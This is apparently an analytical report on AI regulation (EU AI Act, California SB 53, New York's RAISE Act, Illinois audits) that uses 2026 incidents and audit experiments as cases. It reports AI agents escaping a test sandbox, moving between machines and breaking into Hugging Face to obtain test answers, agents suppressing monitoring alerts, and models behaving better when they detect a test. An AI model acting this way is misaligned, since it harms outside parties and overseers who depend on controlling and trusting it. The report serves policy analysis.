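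In September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This would reduce its dependence on the developers' own results, but only if it knows which models to ask for.

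On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Part of the problem is therefore that sometimes neither the companies nor the Commission know what the agents are doing, which a duty to report known incidents cannot fix.

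*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

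In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a finding that either company had broken the Act. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. If the Commission pursues that theory, the companies will have a strong reason to ask the EU courts how far the Act applies to their own testing.

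## California's SB 53 and the OpenAI incidents of 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, regulates frontier AI and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers the risks of developing and using a model as well as releasing it, so it avoids the EU's dispute over unreleased models. Yet when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems, the law apparently did not require OpenAI to tell the state.

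### A promise the developer writes itself

The largest developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to. SB 53 made this compulsory for "large frontier developers", which have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe how the company deals with ten subjects, among them:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe
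- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased models
- the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around human oversight

The Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

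The law leaves the developer to choose its own safety thresholds and safeguards, but requires it to follow the framework it publishes. The developer can change the framework at any time without official approval. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, so the public may learn of a change only after it has taken effect.

| What the developer must provide | Who receives it | When |
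|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Reviewed every year; material changes published within 30 days |
| Report on a new model, with a summary of its risk assessments | The public | By the day of release |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovering it |

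If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot use California's records law to obtain the incident reports or the summaries on internal use. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

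The law gives the Office no power to inspect a developer. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, if a developer breaks its own framework, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or makes a false statement about its compliance. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least 15 times as high.

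Suppose that following its own framework would force a developer to delay a model at a cost of $20 million. Breaking the framework and paying the fine would be cheaper, even if the state were certain to find out. KPMG was in a similar position when it decided not to register its tax shelters. However, the state might be able to fine the developer for several violations, since SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. The developer may also worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

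### Protection for whistleblowers

A regulator that cannot inspect a company has to rely on people inside it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a penalty such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

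Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They must tell the employee every month what they have done about the concern, and every quarter they must show the disclosures to officers and directors, except an officer or director whom the employee has accused.

A covered employee, however, is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the servers and notices test agents reaching the internet might not qualify. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. The engineer might struggle to claim even that protection without being able to name a law that the agents' escape broke.

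### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about compliance began about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and chief executive Sam Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework called for special safeguards to stop models in that category from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

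The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI violated its own framework and therefore the law.

OpenAI said it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report it had published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It had no definitive test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

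The two sides therefore disagreed about the meaning of a sentence and a fact. Outsiders could at least read the sentence, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity in it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might treat a safety framework the same way. But OpenAI had published its clarification with the model, and the Midas Project objected that the company should have settled the meaning before the release. A company that can clarify a promise on the day it has to keep that promise gets much of the benefit of amending it. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes but does not mention clarifications.

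Outsiders could use the released model, but they could not see how close it had come to OpenAI's limit for autonomy or whether any of the experts had disagreed. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. This was a good reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, though success on a public benchmark doesn't prove that a model meets a company's own definition of long-range autonomy.

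The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and it appears to have announced no finding since. A court might not accept ambiguity as a complete defence. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such excuse for breaking the framework itself.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it as needed.

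### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic used that freedom to change its plan later the same month. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, who carry on, so its pause may do little for safety. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

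SB 53 lets developers publicly revise their promises, so this was neither avoidance nor evasion. But the first section's cost model left out this option. A developer that finds its framework burdensome can replace it if it publishes a justification and accepts some criticism.

Other companies have made similar changes. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Each withdrawal makes it easier for the remaining companies to argue that they cannot risk stopping alone.

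Developers should arguably be allowed to revise their frameworks, because testing methods change quickly and a company that could never withdraw a promise would probably promise less. Revisions can also make a framework stricter. OpenAI began to rewrite its safety rules after the July attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

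In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released. By OpenAI's account, which KQED summarises, the attack on Hugging Face developed as follows:

1. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, so that the test would show their full ability.
2. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages.
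3. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access.
4. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials and other methods.

About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which draws on the state's later lawsuit. Hugging Face said the agents had gained access to five customer datasets.

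Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems, then publicly disclosed it on 16 July without naming OpenAI. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its own part five days later.

### Why the attack was not a reportable incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and another depends on the definition of catastrophic risk.

| Kind of incident | Did the July attack qualify? |
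|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, causing death or injury | No, as there were no reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | No, as the known harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | No, although OpenAI did lose control |
| A model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

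The cyberattack closely matched the conduct that worried the Legislature, because models that had evaded their developer's control carried it out without meaningful human supervision. But it did too little damage to count as the second kind of incident.

The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not apply, although KQED says the law expressly excludes this sort of evaluation. OpenAI would have a better argument that exploiting a software flaw is not deception, or that the attack did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack was probably outside the reporting duty, but a court could reject either argument.

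A wider definition might not have produced an earlier warning of this attack. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A wider definition could have helped with earlier incidents, such as the one in May, when OpenAI's agents flooded the RubyGems software library. If OpenAI had noticed that incident at once and been required to report it, California would have known by June that the agents were reaching outside systems.

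A later OpenAI disclosure may describe the fourth kind of incident. In early October, the company said that agents used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. OpenAI may have reported this to the Office of Emergency Services, but outsiders cannot tell because incident reports are confidential.

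### The subpoena and the lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the company said it looked forward to providing information. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

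The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state says OpenAI's public assurances that it kept such tests under strict control were misleading. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. No court has tested these claims.

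According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, which would leave about two thirds undisclosed. The total doesn't show how serious the incidents were, because an agent opening a blocked website might count the same as one breaking into a company.

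The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the incidents. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions. If that is true, then four months after the attack California still lacked much of the information it wanted, even though it had the power to demand it.

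OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so. It complained that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

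That complaint has some merit. Much of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI's own reports, and a company that discloses less gives prosecutors less to use. Other developers may decide to disclose as little as the law allows. The state can reply that it is also suing over the assurances OpenAI gave before the attack, and that tolerating false assurances would make honest disclosure less valuable.

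### General laws applied after the harm

The suit relies on two broad laws that are much older than frontier AI. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and the state argues that unsafe testing puts everyone who uses connected computers at risk. The complaint's title page cites these two laws and not SB 53, but the ban on unlawful practices lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which could be a breach of SB 53 if those policies were part of the published framework.

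SB 53 made this approach possible by stating that its duties add to those under other laws. A legislature that wanted to give developers certainty could have made the new duties replace the existing ones, and California would then have had far fewer grounds to sue.

The two general laws are standards in the sense used by tax lawyers. They covered conduct that the incident definition missed, just as broad anti-abuse doctrines can cover tax shelters that satisfy the detailed rules. They also offer remedies that SB 53 does not provide against a developer that breaks its framework. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The fixed penalties may matter less, because at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, 80 incidents and two defendants would cost OpenAI $400,000, less than the maximum for one breach of SB 53. But courts have sometimes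 counted each misleading message to the public as a separate violation, which could make the total far larger.

A standard of this kind gives a developer little guidance in advance. OpenAI could not have looked up how isolated a sandbox must be to avoid creating a public nuisance. The state began to investigate only after the agents had attacked someone and the victim had said so. Public nuisance cases can also be slow. The case that Californian cities and counties brought against former makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. OpenAI would replace the models involved in the 2026 incidents many times over a similar period.

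### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

In August 2026, before the suit, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The monitoring duty would address a weakness that a wider reporting duty would not, because a developer that does not monitor its agents may not detect the incidents it is required to report.

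The proposed definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It might not cover agents that post on a public website without permission or take over the developer's own systems. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents took over the company's own systems and gained administrator access to critical ones. OpenAI separately requested stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, which would partly address that risk.

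According to The Next Web, OpenAI opposed a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests before some releases, and it did not support SB 53 until Governor Newsom had signed it. Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill. Calvin welcomed OpenAI's new request but found the company's account of its past support "a little funny". Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that OpenAI could advertise the power of its unreleased models while taking credit for slowing them down.

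A company may support a sensible rule for selfish reasons. Monitoring is expensive, so a developer that has already decided to pay for it gains if its competitors must pay too. But OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether the Legislature had time to act, so the request committed OpenAI to little. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models in training if the law stayed the same.

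*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also concludes that the government needs fuller information about serious incidents. It describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies verify their claims. California must still decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports, and the report argues that these early choices will shape the state's oversight for years. It also calls for a stronger system of outside evaluation.

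The law currently relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. It requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an audit, as an Illinois law will. Few people are able to verify such claims. One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and co-wrote the case for regulating companies instead of models, is now at OpenAI. Such moves bring expertise into government and industry but may also make each side more sympathetic to the other.

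### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version differed considerably from SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it closer to the California law. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the two laws' scope as largely identical, and *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences "minor but meaningful".

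The main difference for incidents is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is also setting up an office for frontier AI within its financial regulator. A shorter deadline and a higher fine would make little difference to an event like the Hugging Face attack if it fell outside the definition of a reportable incident. A specialised office could matter more, because its staff would have time to question what developers send them.

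### Attempts to override state laws

A federal law could displace, or pre-empt, both statutes, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The first serious attempt was a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI laws and directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order. In October 2026, the California Attorney General's Office counted three federal attempts that Attorney General Bonta had opposed (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

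Other proposals would copy the state laws before replacing them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's June 2026 plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the main duties from the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a draft Great American AI Act by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan also closely follows the three state laws, though it was unclear whether Congress would pass it.

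Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers should not have to follow a different law in every state. That argument is weaker for frontier AI than for many other subjects, because the California and New York laws are already so similar. A national law would, however, cover developers everywhere, and federal agencies have technical and security expertise that few states can match.

The effect of a federal law would depend largely on whether it let states set stricter rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice, while stricter bills failed. If Congress copied these laws and barred states from going further, California could not fix its incident definition on its own.

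Pre-emption might also affect cases like the one against OpenAI. A federal statute that displaced only laws written for frontier AI would leave the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law in place. One that displaced any state law as applied to AI development could remove those too. Congress would then have to write definitions that anticipate the kinds of incident California's definitions missed.

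## Safety tests and audits run or paid for by the developer

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test. In these tests, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory, so its wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. The software checked for this and other signs, such as how long the engine had been running. If it detected a test, it ran the emission controls at full strength. In normal driving it turned them down, and the engine emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

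The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, discovered the difference between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions by accident. It expected diesel cars to be cleaner in the United States than in Europe and hired engineers at West Virginia University to gather evidence. In 2013 they put measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel could comply.

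The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators would not approve its 2016 diesels. The deception was evasion, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

In Europe the problem went well beyond one company. The same research group had found in 2014 that modern diesels emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit on the road. The laboratory test was undemanding, and manufacturers knew exactly what it involved. Several also turned down their emission controls in cold weather, relying on an exception for protecting the engine. The EU's Court of Justice rejected one version of this argument in 2022, in cases about software that kept emission controls fully on only between 15 and 33 degrees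 Celsius.

From September 2017, the EU required new types of car to pass a harder laboratory emissions test and a road test with portable equipment. The road limit was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit and later 1.43 times. Since 2020, national authorities have had to check cars already on sale, and the European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

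### What the developer can choose

Regulators designed the emissions test that Volkswagen had to pass, but no official test exists for most of the dangers that worry AI legislators. Under SB 53, developers also write their own safety frameworks. A developer can therefore choose which tests to run, and it may prefer those its model is likely to pass.

A developer can also choose which version of a model to test. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top of LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Meta's announcement mentioned that the ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, but the version it released was different. Researchers later counted 27 private versions that Meta had tried on the site before the launch. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two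 standard deviations too high on average. Chat rankings are not safety tests, but a developer could select a result from several safety tests in the same way.

Test results also depend on how much effort the developer puts into the test. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a simulated cyberattack each time it tries. A developer that runs the test once will probably see a failure. If it runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one success is 64%, which is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve. Better tools or instructions would raise that chance further.

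The developer decides what to publish and when, within legal limits. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. SB 53 now prohibits such a delay for large developers, but it requires them to publish only a summary of their risk assessments.

None of these choices has to involve a false statement, and like the German banks' low default estimates, they can be hard to tell from honest judgement.

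### When the model recognises the test

Researchers at AI companies and independent institutes have reported that advanced models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Some models behave better when they detect a test.

An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas the company accounts used in taxation stay the same whoever reads them. Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to detect tests, but an AI developer may not have intended its model to do so and may not know that it does. An honest developer could therefore publish a reassuring result that is wrong, and an honest auditor who repeated the test could get the same result.

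Regulators could require developers to look for the problem and to compare test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use, as the engineers did on the road. But the engineers could buy or borrow a car to test, while outsiders would depend on the developer for most of the records of a model's ordinary use.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Outside auditors can limit a developer's freedom to choose convenient tests, but the company they audit usually pays them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on that company for their fee.

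Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the auditor. As formal safeguards, the regulator certified auditors, barred them from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off any who filed false reports.

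Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently reporting figures without taking all the samples. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly used them.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly moved about half of the plants to a new system for two years, 2009 and 2010:

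- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A common fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

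If the rechecks were independent, an auditor who falsified ten readings had an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants under the old system without warning their auditors. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limits in the auditors' reports and in the rechecks.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
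| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors often reported readings just below the limit. For particles in chimney gases, they put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while rechecks found only 19% in that range. Under the new system, auditors still put 39% of plants there, while rechecks found 14%.

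Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants they were randomly assigned to, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants they could. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of that size is about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit. The estimated effect on air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

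The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants also had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. The researchers also introduced most of the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests they mattered, but they began at the same time for every plant in the new system. Over a longer period, the people doing the rechecks might have started to collude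 with auditors.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### How AI audit schemes compare

The American audit laws and the White House Accord let developers choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's old system let industrial plants choose theirs. None appears to pay auditors from a common fund or to recheck a random sample of their work. Government institutes are closer to Gujarat's reformed system in one respect, because the developer does not pay them for their findings.

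| Scheme | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Access | After a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Published summary; state can seek penalties for breaches |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, with a state list to help | Normally the developer | Depends on the developer's agreement | Developer can stop taking part |
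| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the company's terms | Depends on the company's terms | Potentially the widest | Depends on the company's terms |
| Government institutes | Government | Taxpayers | Models before release, by agreement | No automatic consequence |
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Not specified | Board committee oversees repairs; no penalty |

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), enacted in 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. WSGR Data Advisor describes this requirement as the first of its kind in the United States. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so.

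The auditor must be competent in AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Accountants have developed such standards over decades, but auditors of AI safety have much less to follow. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests in its own framework even if the tests were too easy. The law firm Cooley (2026) may therefore be too generous in seeing the Act as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their methods work.

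According to a summary of the Act by Carahsoft, a technology distributor, the auditor must also have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The developer must also send both to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But an auditor with no shares in a developer may still want to be hired again, an incentive that certification and the threat of removal did not overcome in Gujarat.

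In September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary system in which a state agency designates "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise to assess AI systems. A California State Assembly analysis describes two kinds of assessment, one against state law and the other against an advanced safety standard. AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

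These laws could help buyers or insurers recognise a qualified auditor, but they do not require developers to hire one, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to volunteer. If customers or insurers began to insist on an approved audit, developers would find it harder to avoid one.

### Evaluators inside companies and in government

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and talk to the people who run the tests. It might notice a test the company ran but left out of its report, which an annual auditor could easily miss.

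An embedded AI evaluator would be there at the company's invitation, whereas a bank's resident examiners represent a regulator with legal powers. How well this arrangement checks the company depends largely on whether the company can end it after an unfavourable finding, and whether the evaluator may report that finding to the authorities or the public.

Government institutes have tested models under voluntary agreements since 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. Government evaluators do not rely on developers' fees, and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. However, they need developers' cooperation, and an institute that fears losing access to the next model might soften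 its findings on the current one.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the review would give agencies a month of early access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to build new ones or investigate a strange result.

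Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework for these reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The groups supported safe innovation but objected to a confidential process. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell what a completed review covered.

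### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to bring in an external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the findings and make sure that the company fixed any problems.

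Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, and does not require companies to publish the audit reports. The Accord also does not specify who may act as an auditor. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, argues that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an auditor who helped design the controls under review. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on auditors' work. Her firm would profit from such requirements, but the Gujarat results support independent checks.

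At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They may therefore have to choose their auditors before agreeing on the standards the auditors should apply.

The Accord could still have some effect. Directors who receive a written warning about a danger will find it harder to claim later that they did not know about it. A company that falsely claimed to have kept its promises might also face a suit under general consumer law, like the one California has brought against OpenAI. The Accord also suggests that legislators may eventually turn its steps into law.

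### Security and trade secrets

Developers object that each outsider with access to an unreleased model creates another opportunity for theft. A model's weights can fit on a few hard drives, and anyone who copied them would have the model without paying to train it. An auditor may also learn about valuable training methods and later work for a competitor. Publishing a detailed account of how a safeguard failed could help criminals get past it.

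These concerns are serious, but they apply more to some kinds of access than to others. An auditor checking whether a developer ran a promised test needs test records and staff interviews, not a copy of the weights. An auditor testing the model itself can work on the developer's machines. Financial auditors and bank examiners already see valuable secrets under duties of confidentiality. Illinois follows this approach by requiring auditors to obey the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026).

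However, the developer writes those rules and could make them strict enough to obstruct an audit. The auditor could cite the Act's guarantee of access to everything "reasonably necessary", but a dispute over those words might outlast the audit. The fear of helping criminals is a good reason to keep parts of a report from the public, but a weaker one to keep them from the state. Yet DLA Piper finds no provision explicitly entitling any Illinois agency to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep a copy while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. Officials could read the full report on the developer's premises, which would limit the risk of a leak.

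### Adapting the Gujarat design

A regulator that wanted to copy the Gujarat experiment could collect a fee from every large developer, pay auditors from that fund and assign them to developers at random. It would oversee far fewer companies than the 473 plants in the experiment, but it would also have few qualified auditors to choose from, and many of them may have worked for the developers or hope to. Random assignment would still stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor, even with only a handful of candidates.

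Annual reassignment would probably work badly for AI, since an auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where a client's business is hard to learn. A three-year term, for example, would let the auditor use that knowledge without having to please the developer to keep the job.

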